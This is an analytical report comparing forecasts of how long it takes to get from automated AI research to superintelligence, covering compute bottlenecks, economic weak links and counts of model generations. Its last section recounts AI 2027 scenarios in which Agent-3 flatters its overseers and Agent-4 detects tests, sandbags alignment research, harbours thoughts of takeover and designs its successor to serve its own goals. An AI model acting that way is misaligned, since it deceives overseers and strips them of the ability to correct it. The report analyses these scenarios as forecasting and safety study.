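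| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to Tadepalli, GATE uses a central value of 0.61 for tasks in the economy, and its range goes up to 0.83. The value for AI research might be quite different.

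Anthropic's recent acceleration can't show which elasticity is right. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.61 gives about twice as much research and an elasticity of 1 gives about three times as much, and the evidence from one company is too rough to tell these apart. With a thousand times the labour, the same two elasticities give 3 times and 32 times as much research.

The AI 2027 forecast's median estimate is that people alone would need 114 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence (ASI), and that AI would cut this to less than six months. If chips limited the speedup to 29 times, the same work would take about four years. If they limited it to 3 times, the work would take 38 years, although a company would have many more chips long before then.

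### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so they could check how far the companies shifted towards it. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

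Their first model treats computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. With equal starting weights, a thousandfold rise in labour would then produce about 330 times as much research. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper, because the largest models kept growing. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing.

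The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both estimates, particularly the second, could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. A constant ratio would not bias the results, even if it was not one-third.

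The choice between the models depends on whether experiments must grow with the systems they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms also raise the effective size of the frontier model, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

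The best reason to doubt a very low elasticity comes from a thought experiment. An AI company with today's chips whose staff thought ten times more slowly than today's researchers would surely make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if adding labour helped a great deal up to the present level and hardly at all beyond it. It would be a little less strange than it looks, though, because companies choose their staff and chips together and try not to leave either idle.

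Even an elasticity of 1, which imposes no ceiling, could stop the acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimates that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. If labour therefore contributes only a third of research effort, the return to research, r, falls by a factor of three, which takes the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold of 1.

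This adjustment lengthens the later doublings most. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and research speed is proportional to effort (λ = 1). With the original r of 1.9, ten doublings take about three and a half months without the adjustment and about 20 months with it. With an original r of 1.2, the adjustment raises the time from about six months to just over six years.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments to replace this kind of calculation. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group discovers, or check whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones. Testing at the frontier would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest starting more cheaply, by asking research managers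 how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

If chips turn out to limit research, the length of the gap depends on how fast companies can get more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. They also note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

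### The weakest link

The economist Charles Jones makes a more general argument about bottlenecks. He argues that production depends on many tasks, and being extraordinarily good at most of them doesn't make up for being slow at the rest. He compares this to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite evidence, which is that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times as productive.

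Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into numbers. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one task can replace another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

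In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines in every industry instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

All of these dates are about the economy. Neither scenario has a date for a SAR or superintelligence, and both would be compatible with a six-month gap. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

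The same formula can describe AI research, where it is relevant to when full automation arrives. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks that make up 95% of research costs. Research then speeds up by a factor of only 3.6 if σ is 0.3, but by a factor of 108 if σ is 0.61. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of what might be left: a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

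A SAR can, by definition, make that decision as well. Weak links of this kind may therefore delay the SAR's arrival by years, but they cannot lengthen the gap after it, at least within AI research.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly dispute the speed of automation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario it discusses has growth of 13%. Jones and Tonetti's historical figures are also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks people had automated in each period, and call this measurement "heroic". The estimates show the automated share of tasks in American business rising from 72% in 2000 to 81% in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with little supervision rose by 25 percentage points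 in five months. The two measures are not equivalent, but a model fitted to the historical pace may be a poor guide to a company automating as fast as Anthropic.

### Learning from the rest of the world

Superintelligence also requires skills outside AI research, such as diplomacy or farm management. An AI may not be able to learn all of them inside a data centre, so there could be a long gap between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence.

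*When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which goes back about 20 years. Waymo rented a car park next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco for its idle cars. At night the cars crowded in and kept honking at one another. The developers evidently hadn't anticipated this, and discovered it only because they were running a large service in a real city. In AI 2027, by contrast, AI becomes superhuman at everything from biology to business strategy with little help from biologists and little opportunity to run a business.

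Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields. In AI research, mathematics and coding, a system can quickly find out whether an attempt worked, but in biology it may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Human examples will also become less useful, because people may not be able to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can.

Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate alone. Suppose every tenfold gain in software efficiency adds 10 points to an AI's score at designing algorithms, but adds 10, then 5, then 2.5 points, and so on, to its score at running a business. However fast the software improves, the business score never rises by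 more than 20 points in total. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but do not estimate how long the broad abilities would lag behind.

One reply is that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in every field. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The other reply is that copies of an AI can pool their experience. Ten thousand copies working in offices for one week would collect more than 190 years of experience between them. Pooling helps with skills that people learn through practice, such as negotiating or managing staff. It helps less when learning requires waiting for a slow process. A crop, for example, takes a season to grow no matter how many fields are planted at once.

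Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They also argued that developers improve an application by using it in the field, and that safety requirements slow this process where mistakes could cause serious harm. Their forecast was about AI's effects on society, and they did not estimate the time from a SAR to superintelligence. They doubted that superintelligence was a useful way to think about AI's future.

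Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, also argued for long timelines in 2025, but his best-known forecast is for the arrival of automation: he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 2045. He thought this would take much more computing power and data from across the economy, and that software research inside AI companies was unlikely to set off an explosion by itself. Jones also thinks AI research alone would not be enough, but unlike Jones, Erdil expected extremely fast economic growth once AI could do most work.

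If a SAR arrives in 2027, as several forecasters now expect, Erdil's date for remote work will look much too late, but it could still be right because other remote jobs could take longer to automate. His reasons would still be relevant to the gap, because an AI that can do all of AI research might need years to become superintelligent if it needs data from thousands of workplaces to master other jobs.

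In *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from the pattern of recent progress. He describes AI as getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects its success rate on many tasks to rise from 1–5% to about 95% within a few years, and expects it to become much better than people at finding bugs and completing coding tasks. But he expects software development to face largely the same constraints as before. He gives this as a reason to doubt a software-driven explosion, but doesn't estimate how long the gap will last.

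### How much better can software get?

Even with enough chips and data, a company might run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have further to go.

Even if one algorithm can be improved enormously, overall progress may be slow if another can't be. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computation, and AI makes the first step 1,000 times as efficient. Training would still need 50.05% of the original computation, so it would be only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for this pattern, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the part it is good at, then slows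 until AI can improve the other part too. A SAR could presumably work on both, so this would matter after full automation only if the second step were close to the limit of its possible efficiency.

Some improvements may also need larger training runs. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale are the ones that take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. In an extreme version of their model,

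C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further does nothing until the company has more chips.

That is a deliberately extreme case. Davidson expects the real dependence on scale to be too weak to matter much. The past record also shows that large gains are possible for at least some goals. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This measures software progress toward an old target, but not how much improvement is still possible at the frontier.

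Forethought guessed that software could become at least a million times as efficient before reaching its limits. Suppose the limit is only a thousandfold, and superintelligence is five years of recent progress beyond the first SAR, with each year worth a tenfold gain in effective compute. Software could then provide three of those five years of progress. The other two would require 100 times as much training compute, which would take nearly four years if it grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chips. The gap would therefore be about four years even if AI made all the software improvements in a week. If the limit were a millionfold, software alone could provide all five years of progress.

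### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have also tried to measure how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. They ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must speed up research for that to happen.

1. **From research to software.** Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort has gone with doubling efficiency.
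2. **From software to capability.** Across past models, doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points to the index.
3. **From capability back to research.** To keep the loop going without extra chips or people, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which comes to roughly 15% per point.

They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%.

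The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort rises less than staff productivity, so the true average gain per point is lower than 9%. But the later points may have added more than the early ones. If the first 10 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 raised that to four times, each of the last 6 added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the value of a point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, citing their work, think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

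The calculation doesn't give a date for a SAR or a length for the gap. It describes research in which people still do much of the work, so an improvement in AI speeds up only part of it. After full automation, the same improvement would raise the output of the entire research workforce, so a one-point gain on the index should speed up research more than it does now, unless chips have become the limit by then.

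## How many generations does each forecast imply?

Forecasts of a gap of about a year usually imply between one and four newly trained systems between automated AI research and superintelligence (ASI). A gap of decades would leave time for dozens or hundreds. Only two of the main forecasts include their own count. The scenario AI 2027 names its systems, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that developers would "turn the crank" only a few more times. The other counts are converted from years or computing power, and can vary widely with the method of conversion.

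### Converting time and computing power into generations

The counts below follow these rules:

1. If a scenario names its systems, count the ones that appear after the starting milestone.
2. If a forecast gives only a length of time, divide it by the length of a training run. The largest runs take about three months, so a year has room for four of them, one after another.
3. If a forecast gives a gain in effective compute, count the hundredfold jumps in it, each about the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A hundredfold jump is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so divide the orders of magnitude by two.

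Dividing the forecast time by the length of a training run gives the number of systems a company has time to train, while counting jumps measures how much AI has to improve. Suppose superintelligence takes 100,000 times as much effective compute as the first superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is five orders of magnitude, or two and a half jumps of 100 times each. If a company reaches superintelligence in a year with four new systems, each has about 18 times the effective compute of the last. If it takes 20 years with one new system a year, each has only 1.8 times as much.

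If training runs keep their current length, the number that fit in a gap is an upper limit on the number of generations, because companies don't always start a new run as soon as the last one ends. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the time between frontier models at one to two years, although each took only about three months to train. At that pace, a one-year gap would contain at most one new system.

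### Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that AI could go from expert level to vastly superhuman in a year or less. He starts from AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, which is close to a SAR. His calculation goes as follows:

1. By 2027, companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. The AIs might soon work at 10 to 100 times human speed.
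2. Human researchers had been making algorithms about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, or a little over threefold. Ten years at that rate is five orders of magnitude.
3. The AIs would put in about a million times as much research effort. They would have no extra chips for experiments, so he assumes that progress becomes only ten times as fast. Ten years of progress then takes one year.

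If each generation is a hundredfold jump, five orders of magnitude make two and a half generations. Aschenbrenner compares the gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took two new models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The two counts differ because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than a hundredfold. His remark about turning the crank could mean one, two or three more generations, and at most four training runs fit in a year. So all the methods give between one and four generations.

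The tenfold speed-up is the weakest part of the calculation. Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, but thinks automated researchers could use it at least ten times as well as people do. They could test more ideas at small scale and might learn to predict many results without running the experiment. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10, but these are informal opinions about work that people still direct.

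If chips instead limited the speed-up to a factor of 3, as they would with an elasticity of 0.61, ten years of progress would take more than three years. There would still be two and a half jumps, but the company would have time for 13 training runs instead of 4.

Forethought's simulations imply that the chance of gaining more than five orders of magnitude within a year is somewhere between 20% and 60%.

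Aschenbrenner also describes a slower path, in which the last 10% of a researcher's job is especially hard to automate. Progress then becomes ten times as fast by 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade. Much of that delay comes before full automation, so it postpones the start of the gap between automated research and superintelligence more than it lengthens the gap.

### The forecasts side by side

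In the table, † marks a count that is a conversion, not the source's own claim. "Runs" are consecutive full training runs of three months each, and "jumps" are hundredfold gains in effective compute.

| Forecast | Start | End | Median time | Range | Unit used | Implied generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes (2014) | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | None | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Calendar time | Fast: no full run†. Moderate: 2 runs in six months, 20 in five years†. Slow: 80 runs in 20 years† |
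| Davidson (2023), before full automation | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 3 years | 0.3 to 20 years (80%) | Effective compute | 2 jumps†, at most 12 runs† |
| Davidson (2023), after full automation | AI can do virtually all cognitive tasks | AI greatly surpasses people at them | Less than 1 year | None | Calendar time | Fewer than 4 runs† |
| Situational Awareness (2024) | AI that can do AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | 1 year or less | About two years on the slower path | Orders of magnitude | 1 to 3 turns of the crank; 2.5 jumps†, at most 4 runs† |
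| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | SAR, older definition | None; measures progress within a year | None | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress, 20% chance of more than 10 | Years of progress | 60% chance of more than 1.5 jumps†, 20% chance of more than 5† |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025) | Superhuman coder (SC) | ASI | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years (80%) | Years of human work, divided by uplift | At most 4 runs† |
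| AI 2027, racing ending (April 2025) | SC | ASI | 9 months | About five times faster or slower | Named systems | 2 new systems |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's own view (early 2026) | Automated coder (AC) | ASI | 2 years | 30% chance of less than 1 year, 20% chance of more than 10 | Calendar time | At most 8 runs† |
| Metaculus (late 2025) | "Weak" AGI | Superintelligence | 33 months | 9 months to 11 years (50%) | Months | At most 11 runs† (3 to 44) |
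| Long-gap view: AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | AI vastly better at all professions | Not asked | 10% chance of less than 2 years, 40% chance of more than 30 | Calendar time | 10% chance of fewer than 8 runs†, 40% chance of more than 120† |

Lifland gave his two-year median before November 2026, when he and his colleagues moved their forecast for the SAR to 2027. He expects a faster takeoff if automation comes early, so his current median may well be shorter.

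The AI Futures Model also allows a count of jumps, at least for part of the gap. At the December 2025 median of about 1.35 standard deviations of research taste per order of magnitude, getting from a SAR (about 3 above the median researcher) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR, about 9 above) takes

(9 − 3) / 1.35 ≈ 4.4 orders of magnitude

or 2.2 jumps. Redwood Research's slightly lower guess of 1.2 standard deviations gives 2.5. Kokotajlo's estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was higher, and if the rate rises in proportion, the step takes about 1.6. ASI would be some way beyond this.

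These results are close to Aschenbrenner's two and a half jumps, but the agreement is weak evidence. His figure is just ten years of progress at the rate before automation, and nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is far better.

A longer gap does not necessarily contain more jumps. If a chip shortage slows research, superintelligence still requires the same increase in effective compute, and companies get there in smaller steps. But if AI needs years of practice in hospitals, factories and offices, effective compute is a poor measure of how far away superintelligence is. A company might then train dozens of new systems while it waits for the right data.

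### How training time limits the count

Training time matters most for the shortest gaps. If better algorithms help only after a company has trained a new model with them, and training takes three months, the gap can't be just a few weeks unless the decisive run is already under way when the SAR arrives.

Forethought examined this problem in what it calls a rough research note. The note's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the search for better algorithms goes twice as fast. Suppose a company spends nine months on that search and three months training a model with the results, so that a full cycle takes a year. After five doublings, the search takes four and a half months, but training still takes three.

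To halve the training time as well, the company needs a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally good model with half the computation, in six weeks instead of three months. The full cycle now takes six months. Progress therefore still accelerates with retraining, but its pace doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five. The delay is proportionally larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. For example, if one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two. This assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips to keep shortening it, and the slowdown could be much worse if they can't.

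The note also simulates an explosion in which software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
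| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

As in the earlier models, the infinity can't be taken literally, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the totals. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days.

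This slowdown is much larger than the change from five doublings to six, because the simulation starts with long training runs and research that is already ten times as fast. The simpler calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over. The larger slowdown is more likely if full automation comes suddenly. Research at Anthropic has been speeding up for months, which makes the smaller slowdown more likely. But Chan and colleagues reported runs of three months or more in 2026, so companies may not have started shortening them.

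Shorter training runs let a company train more systems but leave less computation for each. Suppose a company has just finished training a SAR in a three-month run, and its software now doubles in efficiency every month. Each new run uses the same chips and the best software available when it begins. The company can keep using three-month runs or switch to one-month runs, which each provide a third of the computation.

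| During the following year | Three-month runs | One-month runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 4 | 12 |
| Runs that produce something better than the SAR | 3 | 10 |
| Gain in effective compute from each run to the next | 8 times | 2 times |
| Effective compute of the last system, compared with the SAR | 512 times | About 680 times |

The first two short runs produce systems worse than the SAR, because the software has not yet improved enough to make up for using less computation. By the end of the year, both schedules have produced about 1.4 hundredfold jumps, but one has taken three generations and the other ten. A forecast that gives only the total gain is consistent with either schedule.

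### When a company updates a system without retraining it

A company can also improve an existing system. Forethought lists better prompts, better tool use, more efficient ways of running the same model and perhaps fine-tuning. These improvements can take effect almost immediately, and Forethought acknowledges that large ones could make a very fast takeoff possible without any training from scratch.

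Even the simulations with retraining don't contain separate generations, because the company uses half of its training chips to keep training the same AI and the other half to look for better algorithms. Progress is slow at first because the new training adds little to the 100 days already spent. The AI's total effective training compute is 1.6 times the original after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. By then it has gained more than half of a hundredfold jump, measured on a logarithmic scale, although the company hasn't trained any new system from scratch. Ege Erdil made another version of the simulation, in which the company has to train each new AI from scratch.

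The AI 2027 scenario gets from SAR to ASI in four months by combining new systems with continual updates. According to Forethought's note, if training runs take 100 days, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless continual updates bring large improvements.

Continual updates therefore reduce the number of new systems but not the number of jumps. If a company updated its SAR every night until it became superintelligent, the company would have trained no new systems along the way. The number of jumps would still measure how much the system had changed, but not how many distinct versions anyone had a chance to examine.

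### Mistakes in comparing gaps

Two forecasts that agree about everything that happens can still differ by a factor of two or more in their count of generations if one starts at the AC or SC and the other at the SAR. In the racing ending of AI 2027, ASI arrives nine months and two new systems after the SC. Measured from the SAR, the gap is four months and one new system, because only Agent-5 comes after Agent-4.

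Forecasters can just as easily define the end of the gap differently. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI requires far greater ability than the best people have, while the survey of AI researchers also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper. Aschenbrenner compares the difference between superintelligence and an adult to that between an adult and an elementary school child. If one forecaster set the threshold for superintelligence at an AI researcher 6 standard deviations above the median and another set it at 9, the first would count 1.1 jumps from a SAR at the December 2025 rate and the second would count 2.2.

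A subtler mistake is to subtract one median date from another, which can overstate the time between them. Lifland's median dates for the AC and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) were three years apart, but his median for the interval between them was about 1.25 years. Similarly, the median date for superintelligence he gave AXRP, 2036, was four years after his median for the AC, but his median for that interval was two years. He explained that this happens when adding two long-tailed distributions.

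A small invented example shows why. Suppose the AC is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2030 or 2035. Whenever it arrives, TED-AI is equally likely to follow after six months, one year or five years. This gives nine equally likely dates for TED-AI:

| AC arrives | TED-AI six months later | TED-AI one year later | TED-AI five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mid-2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
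| 2030 | Mid-2030 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2035 | Mid-2035 | 2036 | 2040 |

The median date for the AC is 2030, and the median of the nine dates for TED-AI is 2033. The median interval from the AC to TED-AI is only one year, and the interval is one year or less in two-thirds of cases. The median dates are further apart than the typical interval because TED-AI comes late if either the AC or the step after it takes a long time.

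If each training run takes three months, Lifland's median interval between AC and TED-AI leaves time for five runs. Subtracting his median date for AC from his median date for TED-AI would instead suggest time for 12.

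## What alignment work do the scenarios place between generations?

The published scenarios leave from four months to several years for alignment work between the first superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and superintelligence (ASI). Each scenario's ending depends on how much time people have and how hard the writers chose to make alignment.

### Using each system to align the next

In most of the plans, people align the first AIs that can do research, and those AIs then work out how to align their successors. Aschenbrenner argued for this in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the first automated researchers to be close enough to human level for people to align them with extensions of existing methods. For example, AI assistants could help people check work that is too complicated for them to check alone. Companies would then use a large share of their computing power to run millions of these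 AIs, which would study how to align more capable systems.

Aschenbrenner's gap of a year or less makes some such plan almost unavoidable, because people could not do the research fast enough alone. Whether the first step would succeed depends on how hard alignment is. He thought alignment was solvable, but that attempts to solve it could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. He also wanted the United States to have a large enough lead over its rivals to use some of that time for alignment.

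In AI 2027, OpenBrain follows a similar plan, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published in 2023 when they led alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2027, it applies the plan to Agent-3:

1. **Align the system.** OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to follow the Spec, a document that sets out its intended goals and rules. This partly works. Agent-3 is not plotting against the company, but it tries to do what looks good to the staff, which isn't always what is good.
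2. **Check the result.** Agent-3's behaviour is consistent with having adopted the Spec, but also with behaving well only until its circumstances change.
3. **Use it to align the next system.** OpenBrain starts on this step although the second has settled nothing.

The safety team tests Agent-3 in staged situations that give it a chance to misbehave. The team also deliberately trains some models to be misaligned to see whether its methods can correct them, and the methods fail on the worst cases. After months of testing, Agent-3 is honest about machine-learning tasks with answers that researchers can check, but on more philosophical questions it still tells people what they want to hear. The team catches it in fewer and fewer lies, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

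OpenBrain has time to run tests in the six months between Agent-3 and Agent-4, but it has no test that could settle whether its models are aligned. This reflects the writers' view of how hard alignment is. Their guess that Agent-3 would reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read also matters a great deal. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first automated researchers still reasoned mostly in faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

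### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4, which is much more capable. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it can recognise them and behave well.

Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when testers add random noise to it, which suggests that it has been holding back. Tools that look for particular kinds of thought inside its network also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, although these tools are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent system. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

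In October a whistleblower leaks the team's concerns to the press, and the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with its leaders. In the racing ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before. OpenBrain has trained a system, tested it and made a correction, but it never finds out what went wrong, so it does not complete an alignment iteration.

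Agent-4 now has an alignment problem of its own, because it wants its successor to serve its goals. It starts out understanding how AI goals work as poorly as people do. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, notes that Agent-4 effectively solves the problem within about a month. In that month, 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed could do 1.5 million years' worth of work. In November, OpenBrain begins using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to protect Agent-4's interests. The company relies on older AIs, including Agent-4, to monitor Agent-5. December is probably the last month in which people could still regain control.

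The short gap explains why people have only two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5, and why a rival two months behind can put so much pressure on them. It doesn't explain why Agent-4 is misaligned. The writers made it misaligned because that was their best guess about what training would produce. They were much less sure of the particular goals they gave the AIs, which Lifland told AXRP had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

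AI 2027 also assumes that alignment is easy enough for Agent-4 to solve in a month. If it were harder, Agent-4 might have delayed Agent-5 to avoid being replaced by a system with different goals, which would have lengthened the gap between the two.

### Four safer systems in six months

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question the copies separately and get contradictory answers, which gives them enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to Agent-3 and older models and builds a new series of systems.

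| System | Date | Time until the next system | State of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | End of October 2027 | 2 to 3 months | Misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can see how |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | 1 month | Aligned by a new training method, and still readable |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 2 months | People can't read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can |
| Safer-4 (ASI) | April 2028 | | Aligned, though people can't be sure of it at the time |

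People follow the work most closely between Safer-1 and Safer-2. Researchers train Safer-1 in different ways, read its reasoning to see which intended goals it has picked up, and adjust the training. This is a complete alignment iteration and probably contains many smaller ones. AIs do most of the intellectual work, while hundreds of human researchers read the results and argue about them.

Readable reasoning makes the AI less capable at first, so Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. From Safer-3 onward, people depend on each system to oversee the next. AIs write most of the tests for Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe. Some members of the alignment team beg for more time, because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

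Measured from the SAR in August 2027, the gap is eight months and four new systems in this ending, compared with four months and one new system in the racing ending. OpenBrain can take the extra time partly because the government makes rival American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI chips from 20% to 50%. It would have less room for delay in a closer race, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two strong competitors are only one month behind.

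The extra months don't guarantee success, and AI 2027 says that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. They struggled to make one seem realistic, because a long slowdown required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to justify.

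In AI 2027, whether a company aligns its next system depends on much more than time. DeepCent, like OpenBrain, suspects that its AI is misaligned, but it insists on an alignment method that won't slow it down much, and its next system is misaligned too. OpenBrain succeeds over the same months because it accepts a less capable system for a while, and because AI 2027 assumes that readable reasoning is enough to find a training method that works.

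### Buying years with a treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that the United States and China agree to slow down, which the group had found very hard to justify when writing *AI 2027*. The scenario is a recommendation, called Plan A, and it delays superintelligence (ASI) from 2030 to 2040. Without the agreement, getting from top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to ASI would take only two months, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

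Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs under a limit that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses.
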